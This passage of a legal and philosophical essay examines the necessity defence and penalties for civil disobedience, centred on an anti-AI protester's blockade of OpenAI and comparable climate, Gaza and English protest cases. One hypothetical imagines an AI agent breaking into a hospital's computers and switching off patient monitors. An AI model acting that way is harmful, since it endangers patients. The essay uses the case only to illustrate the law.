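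California's instruction doesn't separately require that the act would work, but an act that can't prevent a harm is hard to call necessary to prevent it. This may be the greatest weakness in Kaufmyn's case. Chaining an office door could hardly delay a model, so her side would have to reply that the blockade was meant to work through publicity. Reichstadter said the group's actions had attracted attention around the world. A movement may need many small acts to win a ban, even if none of them would be enough alone.

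That reply makes it harder for her to explain why she didn't stay on the pavement. If she blocked the door to communicate a message, she could have done so from the pavement, although fewer people might have noticed. If she blocked it to stop OpenAI from working, she chose a day when the office was closed. She could say that her arrest attracted the attention, and that may well be true, but a court that accepted this argument would be excusing a crime because it generated publicity.

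Russell's evidence could not solve these problems. It helped to show that a reasonable person could fear advanced AI, as did the warnings of the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, whom Stop AI's members often cite for his estimate of a 20% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the fifth element in the jury instruction requires a reasonable belief that the act was necessary. Kaufmyn said she was surprised by the verdict "given the testimony" Russell gave, but a juror could agree with everything he said about the danger and still think that chaining the door would do nothing about it.

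### *United States v. Schoon*

A federal court would not have examined each element in this way. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that necessity is never a defence to indirect civil disobedience. The decision does not bind California's state courts, and the state's jury instruction contains no such bar. But the decision would apply if Stop AI blocked a federal building in San Francisco and federal prosecutors brought charges.

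In December 1989 about thirty people entered an Internal Revenue Service office in Tucson, Arizona. They chanted that America should keep its tax dollars out of El Salvador, whose government was fighting a civil war with American aid, and splashed fake blood on the counters and walls. Gregory Schoon and two others were among those who ignored an order to leave. At trial, the judge refused to let them argue that they had acted to prevent deaths in El Salvador.

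The appeals court agreed with him, but went further than it needed to. It could have said that these three defendants had not proved their case. Instead it gave reasons why no one who commits indirect civil disobedience could prove necessity:

- the existence of a lawful government policy is not a harm that a court can recognise;
- breaking an unrelated law does not prevent the harm, because somebody else still has to decide to change the policy;
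- people can always ask Congress to change it, so they always have a legal alternative.

The court's reasoning about lawful policy applies less well to AI. Congress had debated aid to El Salvador and voted for it, so a judge who called the aid a harm would have been overruling elected politicians. No legislature had made such a decision about superintelligent AI, and necessity exists partly for situations that legislators did not foresee. The government could reply that elected officials had considered the matter by 2025, since Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was a decision against stricter rules. That argument is stronger now that SB 53 requires companies to disclose and manage catastrophic risk but lets them keep training models.

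The court's point about causation is much better. The fake blood in Tucson could not stop the shooting in El Salvador, just as the chain in San Francisco could not stop a training run. But this is a reason to reject the defence only for acts that don't prevent the harm. Some indirect lawbreaking might prevent it, such as cutting off a data centre's power during a dangerous training run.

The rule that Congress is always an adequate alternative is the least convincing. Congress may need months to pass a law, and a danger may be only days away, so the rule, taken literally, counts an alternative as adequate even when it can't work in time. Its appeal is that it stops people who have lost a vote from asking a jury to overrule the result. That is a serious concern in a democracy, but a judge can address it as California does, by asking each defendant for evidence that the ordinary process was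 too slow.

The court's absolute rule can also be defended on practical grounds, because it makes it harder for defendants to use a trial to spread their message, as Kaufmyn and her co-defendants openly wanted to do. Under *Schoon*, a judge can refuse to hear evidence of necessity at all. But protesters can then go to prison without any court considering whether they were right about the danger. Judge Ferdinand Fernandez agreed with the result in *Schoon* but doubted that the defence should rest purely on weighing consequences, rather than on what is right and proper in the circumstances.

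The rule should not affect someone who deals with an emergency directly. Suppose an engineer sees an agent breaking into a hospital's computers and switching off patient monitors. She can't reach her manager, so she uses a colleague's login, without permission, to shut the agent down, and loses a week of the company's work. She is breaking a rule she doesn't object to, but not as a protest. The harm is happening, her act stops it, and calling the police would take too long. Her case is much closer to the hiker's than to Kaufmyn's, and she would have a good defence even though she prevented a harm far smaller than extinction.

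### Climate protesters

Climate protesters have been testing the defence for longer, and they face the same difficulty with a harm that builds up slowly and depends on many people's decisions. Their most famous success came in Boston in March 2018. Thirteen people who had obstructed construction of a gas pipeline in the West Roxbury neighbourhood planned to call climate experts at a jury trial. Shortly before it began, prosecutors reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions, comparable to traffic tickets. The protesters therefore lost their jury and most of their evidence, but Judge Mary Ann Driscoll let each of them speak briefly and then found them not responsible by reason of necessity.

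The decision shows that a judge can accept the argument, but little more. The protesters no longer faced a criminal conviction, so she risked little by excusing them. The pipeline was already carrying gas, so it is hard to say that the obstruction had prevented anything. A trial judge's finding in an infraction case also doesn't bind other courts.

The Minnesota valve turners had a stronger argument about causation. In October 2016, Emily Johnston and Annette Klapstein cut through chains and closed emergency valves on two pipelines that carried oil from Canada's tar sands. A supporter had warned the company, Enbridge, which shut the pipelines down remotely as a precaution. The oil stopped flowing for a time, so their act interrupted the activity they thought was harmful, whether or not it persuaded anyone.

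Their trial judge decided that they could present a necessity defence, and in 2018 a divided state appeals court let that decision stand. They never had to use the defence, because the judge acquitted them that October when the prosecution finished its case without proving that they had damaged the pipelines, as the charges required. The acquittal did not depend on why they had closed the valves, so it was not a victory for climate necessity, although people sometimes describe it as one.

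In Washington state, Ken Ward closed a valve on another pipeline on the same day as the Minnesota activists, and a jury convicted him of burglary after the judge excluded his necessity defence. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2019 because the judge should have let him present the defence to the jury. But two years later the state's Supreme Court denied the defence to George Taylor, a retired pastor who had stood on railway tracks in Spokane to protest against coal and oil trains. It held that he had reasonable legal alternatives, even though his earlier efforts to persuade officials had not produced the policy he wanted. A protester against AI would find that reasoning very hard to overcome.

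In England, protesters have had more success with a statutory defence than with the general defence of necessity. In October 2007, Greenpeace activists climbed the chimney of the coal-fired Kingsnorth power station in Kent and painted the Prime Minister's first name, Gordon, on it. Prosecutors charged six people with causing about £30,000 of criminal damage. Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person has a lawful excuse if she damages property to protect other property that she believes needs immediate protection, by means she believes are reasonable. The belief must be honest but need not be justified. The climate scientist James Hansen testified about the damage carbon emissions would do, and in September 2008 the jury acquitted all six.

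Kaufmyn would have benefited from a test that depended on honest belief, since her sincerity was the strongest part of her case. But in *R v Hill and Hall* (1988), an English court decided that a plan to cut the fence of an American naval base in Wales was too remote from the aim of protecting nearby homes against nuclear attack, however sincere the women's beliefs were. The Kingsnorth jury did not have to explain why it treated the damage to the chimney differently. The English statute also covers only charges of damage, so it would not have helped with trespass.

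German law justifies an otherwise criminal act if it averts a present danger that cannot be averted in another way, protects an interest that substantially outweighs the one it harms, and is an appropriate means. In November 2022 a local judge in Flensburg acquitted a man of trespass after he had occupied a tree to stop developers from felling a small wood for a hotel. The judge relied partly on the state's constitutional duty to protect the climate. The regional appeals court overturned the acquittal in 2023 and ordered a new trial. It would not let people who think climate policy is too weak enforce a stronger one by committing offences.

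The tree occupier could at least point to particular trees that would stand for as long as he stayed, and the valve turners to oil that had stopped flowing. Such a direct effect seems to help defendants get a hearing, but it hasn't reliably won cases. The acquittals in Boston, Kent and Flensburg came from a jury or a single judge at a first trial, where sympathy could count and nobody had to set a rule for later cases. Appeals courts have to consider later cases, and they have mostly worried about what would happen if everyone with a sincere political fear could claim the defence. Ward's appeal is an exception, but that court decided only that he should have a chance to persuade a jury.

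An AI protester would therefore have a better chance if she could show that a particular model was about to do serious harm, that the authorities had the evidence and could not act in time, and that blocking a particular door would delay the harm. She would probably need an insider's help to prove any of this, because the test results and the release date are usually kept inside the company. Kaufmyn had Russell to explain why such a model might be dangerous, but nobody from OpenAI to tell the jury that one was about to be released.

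## Penalising and punishing civil disobedience

Once a jury convicts a protester such as Wynd Kaufmyn, a judge has to decide what burden to impose on her. Some philosophers think the kind of burden matters as much as its size. They would let the state penalise her for breaking the law, but not condemn her for it.

### Feinberg's distinction

The distinction between penalties and punishments comes from *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965), by the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Both involve hard treatment, his term for something unpleasant that an authority does to a person. A punishment is also a conventional way to express "attitudes of resentment and indignation" (Feinberg, quoted in *Punishment as Language*) and a judgement that the person did wrong. This disapproval may be the authority's own or that of the people it acts for, who in a criminal case are the public.

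Hard treatment and condemnation usually go together, but either can occur without the other. A health officer can quarantine a traveller without blaming him for anything, and a parliament can censure a minister without confining him.

The distinction helps to explain some features of the law. Pomona College's *Feinberg on punishment*, a set of course notes, gives the example of strict liability, under which a court can hold someone responsible who was not at fault. People tolerate this when the result is a fine but not when it is prison. It can be fair to fine a dairy that unknowingly sells contaminated milk, but jailing the owner would condemn someone who may have done nothing blameworthy. Feinberg also used the distinction to expose disguised punishments. A legislature that wants to condemn a group without trying its members may call the burden it imposes a regulation, but the burden still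 expresses condemnation.

Some fines are on the borderline between penalties and punishments. Pomona College mentions those for dangerous speeding and for parking in disabled spaces. Drivers resent someone who takes a disabled space in a way that they don't resent someone who overstays a meter, even if both pay the same amount. Skillen, in *How to Say Things with Walls*, accepts that the word "expression" sums up much of what underlies punishment but objects that it hides a mixture of different things. A prison sentence may vent anger, warn other people and lower the prisoner's standing all at once. If a judge speaks kindly to a protester while sentencing her to jail, the sentence no longer vents anger, but it can still warn others and lower her standing.

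### Lefkowitz's argument

The philosopher David Lefkowitz argued in *On a Moral Right to Civil Disobedience* (2007) that citizens of a liberal democracy must either obey the law or engage in "public disobedience", by which he means civil disobedience that stays within certain limits. *Civil Disobedience and the Duty to Obey the Law* (Pizzato 2018) reconstructs his argument step by step.

The argument starts from basic rights, such as the right not to be injured by someone else's negligence. Nobody can protect everyone's rights alone, so people need a legal system, and each has a duty to contribute to it.

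The next premise is that reasonable people disagree about what the law should say. Careful and honest people may read the same evidence about AI and reach opposite conclusions, because they have had different experiences and weigh values differently. They still need a common rule, and a majority vote gives everyone's judgement equal weight. Someone who simply ignores the result therefore treats her own judgement as worth more than her neighbours'. For this reason, democratic law has authority even over people who voted against it, provided the state respects basic rights and can enforce its laws.

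However, debate has to end so that people can vote, and one side may lose because it was short of time or money. A dozen volunteers with a good argument may lose to an industry that can afford months of advertising. Lefkowitz counts this as bad luck. He thinks an equal vote is not enough, because the right to political participation, properly understood, should reduce the influence of luck as far as possible without stopping the state from doing its job.

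Public disobedience can reduce the influence of luck. It attracts news coverage that a poor group could not buy, and it shows how strongly the group's members feel. A majority that cares less about the question may then reconsider sooner. Lefkowitz concludes that the right to participate includes a right to public disobedience.

His point about time is especially relevant to opponents of frontier AI, who fear that a majority will agree with them too late. His assumption that a democratic decision has gone against the protesters fits them less well. No legislature has voted on whether companies may build superintelligent AI, though opponents who never get a vote are hardly better off than those who lose one.

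If people have a right to disobey in this way, the state should not condemn them merely for using it. Lefkowitz thinks the right requires only this. The state may still impose penalties, for two reasons. Penalties discourage people from disobeying over trivial matters, which keeps total disruption low enough for the state to function. By accepting a penalty, people who disobey can also show that they recognise the costs they have imposed on others and the majority's authority to decide. Lefkowitz even allows jail as a penalty, as long as the state does not use it to express disapproval of their form of protest.

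Officials may still criticise a protester's cause. A mayor may say that Stop AI is wrong about extinction, but not that its members deserve contempt for breaking the law to make their point.

### Which protests the right protects

Lefkowitz's right covers only acts that meet four conditions:

- the protester has good reason to think that politicians and other citizens will understand that she wants a law or policy changed;
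- she does not coerce anyone into changing their views or votes;
- she sincerely and reasonably believes that justice requires the change, and the change would respect everyone's basic rights;
- she willingly accepts the state's enforcement of the law against her.

The second condition does not exclude all violence. Lefkowitz would allow some symbolic destruction of public property, such as a statue.

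Kaufmyn's protest probably qualifies, though not clearly. Her message was easy to understand, and she was willing to accept the consequences. A ban on superintelligent AI would limit what companies may build without obviously violating anyone's basic rights. It is harder to say whether the protest was too coercive. The protesters wanted to stop OpenAI's business, but they chained the door on a Saturday, when the office was closed. If they had kept several hundred people out on a weekday until OpenAI cancelled a training run, the right would not have protected them.

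None of the conditions requires the protester to be correct. Rawls recognised a right only to justified civil disobedience, but that right gives little protection when the officials she is protesting against decide what is justified. Lefkowitz adds that people can't be blamed for failing to do the impossible. Even careful people sometimes reach false conclusions, so others can demand only that they form their beliefs reasonably. The right to vote likewise covers votes for bad candidates.

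Joseph Raz also thought that a right to act must include a right to act wrongly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But he believed that only people in illiberal states have a right to civil disobedience, because liberal states already protect political participation by law. Lefkowitz's point about luck is an answer to this, since a protester may have the legal right to speak but lack the money to reach an audience.

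A judge who applied Lefkowitz's view would have to decide only whether a reasonable person could support a ban, not whether AI is likely to kill everyone. Stuart Russell's testimony would therefore have helped Kaufmyn more than it could under the necessity defence, which requires her to show that chaining the door was necessary. The same right would protect someone who thinks AI will cure cancer and blocks a regulator's door to protest against a ban.

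### Brownlee's rival view

Kimberley Brownlee thinks the right comes instead from people's rights to follow their conscience and express sincere convictions, and that it protects them from penalties as well as punishments. The right is not absolute. The police may remove protesters who block the road to a hospital, for example, because patients have rights too. But Brownlee thinks a judge who has to override the right and punish someone for civil disobedience should apologise to that person.

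She also proposes a new excuse in criminal law, which she calls "demands of conviction", for defendants who had deep and sincere reasons to believe that they were justified. Kaufmyn would have had a good claim to it, since nobody seems to have questioned her sincerity.

In *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), Brownlee objected that Lefkowitz's argument came close to giving minorities a right to be heard, when they have only a right to express themselves. She also thought it would protect only vulnerable minorities. Lefkowitz replied in the philosophy journal *Res Publica* that he was claiming an equal opportunity to shape the debate, which doesn't guarantee anyone an audience. He said the right compensates for common flaws in democratic decision-making, so it belongs to everyone, not only to people who have suffered from those flaws.

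Brownlee was not convinced, and in her rejoinder she imagined someone who supports an existing law on abortion that most people also support, while a powerful minority campaigns to restrict it. A similar case could arise over AI if most voters supported a legal limit on training runs but the industry was close to persuading legislators to repeal it. A supporter of the limit who blocked a doorway would be defending both the law and the majority view, so on Brownlee's reading, Lefkowitz's argument would give the protester no right to do so. Brownlee's own account protects supporters and opponents of the limit alike.

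Lefkowitz can reasonably answer that a right can belong to everyone even if the reason for it applies mainly to some people. The secret ballot exists because some voters would otherwise face pressure, but voters don't have to prove they would face pressure before voting in secret. The supporter of the limit may also have bad luck of her own if the industry has better access to legislators than she does.

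Their disagreement about penalties is harder to resolve. Brownlee points out that a penalty is not voluntary, so paying one is a poor sign of respect for other citizens. One protester may pay because she accepts the majority's authority and another only to avoid prosecution, and an observer can't tell them apart. A third may think the penalty is unjustly high. Brownlee suggests, half seriously, that if the aim is to let people acknowledge the costs of their protest, a scheme could let them volunteer money or work.

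She seems right about the symbolism. The case for penalties is stronger if it rests on costs alone. Someone has to pay for the police officers who cut the chain, and a modest charge discourages people from blocking doors every week. Brownlee replies that deterrence is also a main purpose of punishment, so penalties that deter are harder to distinguish from punishments. But Feinberg distinguished the two by whether they express condemnation. A parking fine also deters people, and hardly anyone thinks it condemns them.

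Lefkowitz wants fines high enough to be "a genuine sacrifice" but not so high that they discourage almost all protest. Brownlee's most practical objection is that a burden this heavy, imposed by a criminal judge, will feel like punishment to everyone involved. Civil disobedience is not itself an offence, so the judge also has to deal with the trespass or damage. If he fines a protester for the disobedience and then punishes her for the trespass, he may be counting one act twice.

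*In Defense of Penalizing (but Not Punishing) Civil Disobedience* (Lefkowitz 2018) attributes the dispute to two deeper disagreements, one of which is about what a right is. For Brownlee, a right is a weighty consideration that the state may sometimes override, so she can say both that police may clear the road to the hospital and that the protesters had a right to be there. For Lefkowitz, a right settles what the state may do, so if a penalty is justified, the protester had no right not to be penalised.

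The other disagreement is whether to design principles for a society where everyone follows them or for one where some people don't. A perfectly disciplined official could fine a protester without expressing contempt for her. Brownlee's worry about mixed messages is much more serious if real officials lack that discipline.

### Pizzato's objection

Pizzato accepts that public disobedience can reduce the influence of luck and need not weaken the state, but he doubts that this is enough to create a right to it. Lefkowitz argues that people have a duty to contribute to the legal system in a way that respects other citizens. A protester who accepts a penalty may show respect, but Lefkowitz never explains how breaking the law contributes to the system. Without that explanation, the duty to obey that Lefkowitz defends remains a reason to reject the right.

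Pizzato considers two ways Lefkowitz could close the gap in his argument. Lefkowitz could say that disobedience does contribute, because it makes an imperfect democracy fairer. This is true of some protests, but a rich group that already dominates the debate doesn't make democracy fairer by blocking a road. Alternatively, he could admit that disobedience sometimes breaches the duty but argue that its value always outweighs the breach. He would then have to explain why this is true regardless of how serious the barriers to participation are and which law the protester broke. Pizzato thinks only the second approach could establish a general right.

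The gap matters less for sentencing than for the protester's own decision. Governments often have good reason not to punish people who act wrongly. A columnist may do wrong by publishing a careless attack on a politician, but a government that punished careless columnists would frighten careful ones too. Similarly, a legislature could decide that the harm to public debate from condemning peaceful protesters who break the law outweighs the benefit, without deciding whether each of them had a duty to obey. This conclusion is weaker than Lefkowitz's, because the legislature would be making a policy choice that it could later reverse.

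### Kaufmyn's sentence

Jail is the part of Kaufmyn's sentence that is hardest to describe as a penalty. Feinberg wrote of the prisoner that "the very walls of his cell condemn him", though this isn't true of everyone in jail. A man awaiting trial may be held in the same jail as a convicted thief, although no court has found that he did anything wrong. American judges can also jail a witness for civil contempt until he agrees to testify, and the law doesn't treat this as punishment, because he can leave as soon as he obeys. But Kaufmyn went to jail for a fixed term after a jury convicted her of crimes, and by ordinary convention that condemns her. IBTimes UK quoted Russell as saying that she "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished".

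A state could in theory create a separate kind of detention for protesters and persuade the public that it carried no blame. That would take a lot of effort for little benefit, since a fine can also discourage frivolous protests. Jail may not have discouraged Kaufmyn, who, according to NDTV, had already spent short periods there for protests over nuclear disarmament and international conflicts.

The fines and fees come closest to Lefkowitz's idea of a penalty, but a flat fine can become a price that only rich people can comfortably pay. A fine of $1,000 is 2% of the income of a teacher who earns $50,000 and 0.02% of the income of an investor who earns $5 million. The philosopher William Smith worries that a wealthy minority could keep paying and protesting until the majority gave in to avoid the trouble. Pizzato answers that such a campaign would be coercive, so the right to civil disobedience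 wouldn't cover it. Lefkowitz suggests setting fines as a percentage of income or wealth. At 2% of income, the investor would pay $100,000. Using a percentage doesn't help if a rich supporter pays everyone's fines.

Kaufmyn could instead do 16 eight-hour days of community service. Nobody else can do the work for her, so it is harder for a donor to buy her out of it. The burden is still unequal, because a retired teacher can spare 16 days more easily than a parent with two jobs. The service would also take up many more days than her seven in jail, but it expresses less blame, because people volunteer for the same kind of work.

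The 20-yard stay-away order against Kaufmyn seems meant to prevent another blockade. It need not condemn her, just as a court that orders a factory to stop polluting a river need not condemn its owner. But it also appears to keep her off the pavement where the police had said she could protest. A narrower order would forbid her to block the doors but let her hold a sign beside them. On Lefkowitz's view, the extra restriction matters even if the order is only a penalty, because it takes away a lawful means of participating.

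A criminal record states a court's public finding that a person committed a crime, and employers and landlords often treat it as a judgement of the person's character. Feinberg thought that it becomes a stigma. The name of the offence can also mislead. Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, sat in front of a locked office, but a stranger would not guess that from one of the resulting convictions, which was for refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot. For a young engineer, who may need a visa or a security clearance, the record could be the worst part of the sentence. A penalty, like most parking tickets, would leave no criminal record.

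Official comments can also turn a burden into a punishment. When Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco District Attorney, announced the verdict on 9 June 2026, she said that it sent "a resounding message rejecting the notion that protesters can endanger public safety". She was condemning the way Kaufmyn had protested, which Lefkowitz's account forbids if the protest was within the right to civil disobedience. His account would have allowed her to say that Kaufmyn was wrong about AI, but she did not discuss AI.

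Jenkins could reply that she was condemning the danger, not the disobedience. A chained door can be dangerous in a fire, and no theory of civil disobedience requires officials to be neutral about that. But she did not explain in her announcement whom the protesters had endangered. An announcement suited to a penalty would have given the facts, the sentence and a reminder that people may protest on the pavement, and left out the message.

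### An employee who leaks unlawfully

Suppose an employee gives a reporter a memo showing that her managers ignored a failed safety test. The memo also describes a secret training method, so the disclosure is unlawful. She wants the government to regulate such tests, and after the story appears she admits she was the source.

Lefkowitz's argument about luck supports a whistleblower who reveals a failed test at least as strongly as it supports a protester. Voters can't weigh a danger they have never heard about, and more airtime wouldn't help a group that didn't know the test had failed. She also leaves the public free to decide what to do, so she does not coerce anyone. If she stayed anonymous or fled abroad, she would not meet the condition that she accept enforcement of the law. She might also fall outside the right if she only wanted the company to fix its product, because the right protects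 only attempts to change law or policy. Brownlee's account could protect her in that case too, since it depends on her convictions.

Lefkowitz's right would limit only what the state could do to her, so it would not stop the company from dismissing her or suing for its losses. Damages that compensate for a loss don't condemn anyone, but the extra damages that American trade secret law allows for a wilful and malicious breach are close to a punishment, even though a private company asks for them. A court that wanted only to penalise her could order her to pay for the actual loss, return the files and reveal nothing more about the training method.

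This lenient treatment should not extend to an employee who publishes a model's weights or a working protocol for making a virus. A fine can't undo the disclosure, so deterring it matters much more. She has also exposed other people to a risk of death, and a right to civil disobedience based on respect for everyone's basic rights can't cover that.

### A penalty-only regime

A law that penalised AI protesters without punishing them could not apply only to AI protesters. In *Police Department of Chicago v. Mosley* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on picketing near schools because it exempted labour disputes. The law would have to cover every cause, which also follows from the idea that the right to civil disobedience protects people who are mistaken. Anyone who favours such a law for Stop AI would therefore have to consider whether she also favours it for groups she dislikes.

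It could work like this:

- Eligibility would depend on conduct. Protesters would have to act openly, give the police their names, avoid violence, threats and serious damage, and leave emergency exits clear. A judge would not rate their cause beyond checking that it was a sincere attempt to change law or policy and respected basic rights.
- A civil court would hear the case in public and let the protesters explain themselves. They could choose a criminal trial instead if they wanted to argue necessity before a jury.
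- They would pay for the costs they caused and a fine set as a small percentage of income, or do community service. There would be no jail.
- The state would keep a confidential list of past penalties, to identify repeat cases, but would create no criminal record.
- An order to prevent further obstruction would forbid blocking the doors, not standing near them, and would expire after a fixed period.
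- Officials would announce the result without condemning the protesters for disobeying.

If the fine were 1% of annual income, someone in Kaufmyn's position with a $60,000 pension would pay $600, plus her share of the cost of the police operation. If she refused, the state could take the money from her income or tax refund, as it does with other debts. Jailing people who refused to pay would bring back punishment for the protesters least willing to cooperate.

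The fine could rise with each repeated blockade, up to a limit. A group that returned day after day to keep staff from working would lose its eligibility and face ordinary criminal law, because it would be coercing the company. Three short sit-ins in a year are plainly still communication, unlike a month-long occupation, but a judge would have to decide harder cases, such as a group that blocked the entrance every Monday morning.

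The regime would shift some burdens to companies and their staff. OpenAI would probably face more sit-ins and need more guards, and employees who had done nothing wrong might arrive to find the door blocked. A lawmaker could reasonably decide that this was too much to ask of them. Officials would also have to separate eligible protests from dangerous ones, and some officials would favour groups they agreed with, though prosecutors can already do that when they decide whom to charge.

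Some protesters would not want a civil fine in place of a criminal trial either. Kaufmyn said she was prepared to go to jail to draw attention to the danger, and newspapers in several countries reported it when she was jailed. A $600 fine after a short civil hearing would have attracted far less attention, so she might have chosen the criminal trial.

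## How courts sentence conscientious protesters

The English conditional discharge is probably the closest thing ordinary criminal courts have to a penalty without punishment. The court convicts the offender but imposes no punishment unless she commits another offence within a set period. English courts have often given conditional discharges to sincere protesters. They now also imprison some for years, though they still accept that a sincere motive counts in a protester's favour.

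### Lord Hoffmann's bargain

Shortly before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, activists tried to disrupt military activity at Fairford air base and Marchwood port in England. They argued that they were preventing an illegal war. In *R v Jones* (2006), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected that defence. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, wrote that protesters traditionally keep "a sense of proportion", avoid excessive damage or inconvenience, and accept the penalty to show that they are sincere. In return, he wrote, police and prosecutors show restraint, and magistrates consider the protesters' motives when sentencing. Magistrates in these cases had ordered conditional discharges.

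Cammiss, Hayes and Doherty call this "Hoffmann's Bargain" in *Necessity Non Violent Direct Activism and the Stansted 15*. Hoffmann was describing a custom, since the appeal was about defences, not sentences. He also thought that someone in a working democracy can't justify a crime by saying she feared a harmful policy, however reasonable her fear, and that judges should exclude evidence about whether she was right. Under that approach, an English court might never have let Stuart Russell testify for Wynd Kaufmyn, but it could have sentenced her leniently.

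Later judges gave two reasons for leniency. A conscientious protester is less to blame than someone who breaks the law for gain. She may also need less punishment to deter her, because she otherwise obeys the law and may listen when a judge explains why she should respect other people's rights. In *R v Roberts* (2018), three men who had climbed onto lorries during a protest against fracking in Lancashire received prison terms of 15 or 16 months. The Court of Appeal replaced these sentences with conditional discharges after the men had spent about three weeks in custody.

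### *Trowland*

In 2022 Parliament replaced the judge-made offence of public nuisance with a statutory one that carries up to ten years in prison. The old offence had no maximum sentence, but judges treated the new offence as evidence that Parliament wanted severe sentences for some non-violent protests.

That October, Morgan Trowland and Marcus Decker climbed a bridge on the M25, London's orbital motorway, and hung hammocks from its cables. They belonged to Just Stop Oil, which wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Police closed the bridge for about 40 hours. Ní Chearnaigh (2026) reports in *Climate protest and conscientious motivation after R v Hallam* that the closure delayed more than half a million vehicles and cost the economy about £917,000. The trial judge sentenced Trowland to three years and Decker to two years and seven months, after reducing both sentences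 by 25% for their motives.

In *R v Trowland* (2023), the Court of Appeal called the sentences severe but upheld them. It said that judges should consider motive when assessing how blameworthy an offender is, not apply a separate discount at the end, and that the 25% discount was arguably generous. The men had planned carefully and stayed far longer than was proportionate. They had also offended repeatedly while on bail, which weakened the argument that a mild sentence would deter them. Above all, they had meant to cause disruption, whereas a march may hold up traffic only as a side effect.

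Hoffmann's bargain therefore survived, but the sentence now depended mostly on whether the protest was proportionate. The court refused to judge the merits of the cause, so it could not use the danger of climate change as a reason to find 40 hours proportionate. An English judge would presumably take the same approach to a protester's belief that AI will kill everyone.

### The Just Stop Oil appeals

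Sixteen more Just Stop Oil protesters appealed together. In *R v Hallam and Others* (2025), the Court of Appeal reduced the sentences of six.

| Protest in 2022 | Original terms | Terms after appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Planning four days of climbing on M25 gantries | Roger Hallam 5 years; Daniel Shaw, Louise Lancaster, Lucia Whittaker de Abreu and Cressida Gethin 4 years each | Hallam 4 years; Shaw and Lancaster 3 years; Whittaker de Abreu and Gethin 2½ years |
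| Climbing the gantries | 20 to 24 months | Gaie Delap 20 months cut to 18; four others unchanged |
| Occupying tunnels under roads to an oil terminal | 15 months to 3 years | Unchanged |
| Throwing soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* | 20 and 24 months | Unchanged |

The gantry protests delayed 708,523 vehicles for a total of 50,856 hours, an average of about four minutes each. Some people missed funerals. Hallam had told recruits on a video call that he wanted enough disruption to "force" the government to respond. The judges regarded this as coercion, and thought his conduct was worse than Trowland's because he intended gridlock across the motorway network.

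The Court of Appeal still found his five-year sentence excessive. The trial judge had given no weight to the organisers' motives, and the court said motive must count in all but the most exceptional cases. It also did not want to treat Trowland's three years as a benchmark from which sentences could only rise. Gethin got a larger reduction, partly because she was 20 at the time. Delap, a retired teacher, got two months off because her sentencing judge had not fully counted a long curfew, not because of her motives.

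It is therefore impossible to work out how much conscience reduced the sentence. Judges need not state a figure, and Ní Chearnaigh points out that this makes the reduction hard to challenge unless a judge ignored motive completely. Even then, a challenge may fail. The judge in the *Sunflowers* case had made the same mistake, but the Court of Appeal left both sentences alone because they were within the normal range for the offence.

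### Later English rulings

The Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal in *Hallam* in October 2025, so the case remains the leading authority. Later that year the Court of Appeal confirmed that ordinary sentencing principles apply to protests, in a case involving five protesters who had dyed the fountains of the Queen Victoria Memorial red, according to Casemine's *Smith & Ors*. In June 2026 it upheld the convictions of five people over a planned protest at Heathrow Airport, according to Solicitors Journal's *Rosa Hicks and others* (2026). They had received sentences of up to 15 months for what Just Stop Oil's *Heathrow Five lose appeal against convictions for planning Heathrow action* (2026) calls an action that never happened.

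A sentence passed a week later could matter more to people who damage AI facilities. In 2024, four members of the group Palestine Action broke into a factory near Bristol owned by the Israeli arms company Elbit and destroyed drones and computers with sledgehammers and crowbars. One of them, Samuel Corner, also hit a police officer and fractured her spine. He received seven years and eight months. For criminal damage, two of the others received five years each and the third received four years and eight months. Nobody had charged them with terrorism, but the judge found a "terrorist connection" because they had caused serious damage and intended to influence government policy. He treated that as a reason for longer terms, though he gave substantial credit for their good character, according to Reuters' *Four UK pro-Palestinian activists jailed over raid at Israeli firm Elbit* (2026).

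The finding also means they must serve at least two-thirds of their terms and persuade a parole board to release them. Jewish News' *Palestine Action activists who damaged defence firm seek to challenge sentences* reports that they have asked for permission to appeal. Their solicitor says they meant to destroy weapons, not to influence the government.

Under *Hallam*, a political motive can reduce a protester's blame, but Ní Chearnaigh sees a contradiction because a political purpose is also part of the legal definition of terrorism. She thinks most climate protests fall outside that definition because they involve neither violence nor serious damage. Protests against AI could meet it more easily, because the definition in the Terrorism Act 2000 also covers action designed to seriously disrupt an electronic system. Someone who shut down a data centre to make the government ban frontier AI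 might meet it without breaking anything, though someone who blocked an office door for an hour would not.

### The European test

Britain also has to respect the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects expression and peaceful assembly. Courts ask whether one of these rights applies, whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference had a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and whether it was proportionate. The last question usually decides protest cases. English judges must ask whether the sentence is proportionate even if they have already decided that the conviction was.

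The European Court of Human Rights set out its approach to obstruction in *Kudrevičius v. Lithuania* (2015). In May 2003, Lithuanian farmers who wanted higher prices for milk and other products had permission to gather at agreed places, but they instead blocked three major highways with tractors for about two days. A Lithuanian court gave five of them 60 days' custody, suspended for a year, and required them to get permission before leaving home for more than seven days.

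The European judges unanimously found no violation. They accepted that the protest was peaceful and that the Convention applied. But they thought deliberate, serious disruption of other people's lives was not at the core of the right to assemble, particularly when the farmers had other ways to put their case and the government was still negotiating. The authorities had also shown restraint, and the punishment was mild.

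English judges are right to cite the case as showing that disruption weakens a protester's rights, but it doesn't show that four years in prison is proportionate. The farmers served no prison time under their sentences, and the European judges said courts must look especially carefully at prison terms for non-violent conduct. In *Taranenko v. Russia* (2014), the same court found a violation after Russia held a woman for a year before trial and then gave her a suspended three-year sentence for joining the occupation of a government reception area.

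The Court of Appeal held in *Hallam* that trespass also weakens the Convention's protection without removing it. A short sit-in at an AI company's office would therefore probably justify a conviction, but a long prison term would be hard to defend. American judges can also consider a protester's motives, but they have no duty to test each sentence in this way.

### The Golden Gate Bridge trial

On the morning of 15 April 2024, protesters against American support for Israel's war in Gaza stopped their cars across the southbound lanes of the Golden Gate Bridge. Some linked their arms through pipes. The protest blocked traffic into San Francisco for four hours.

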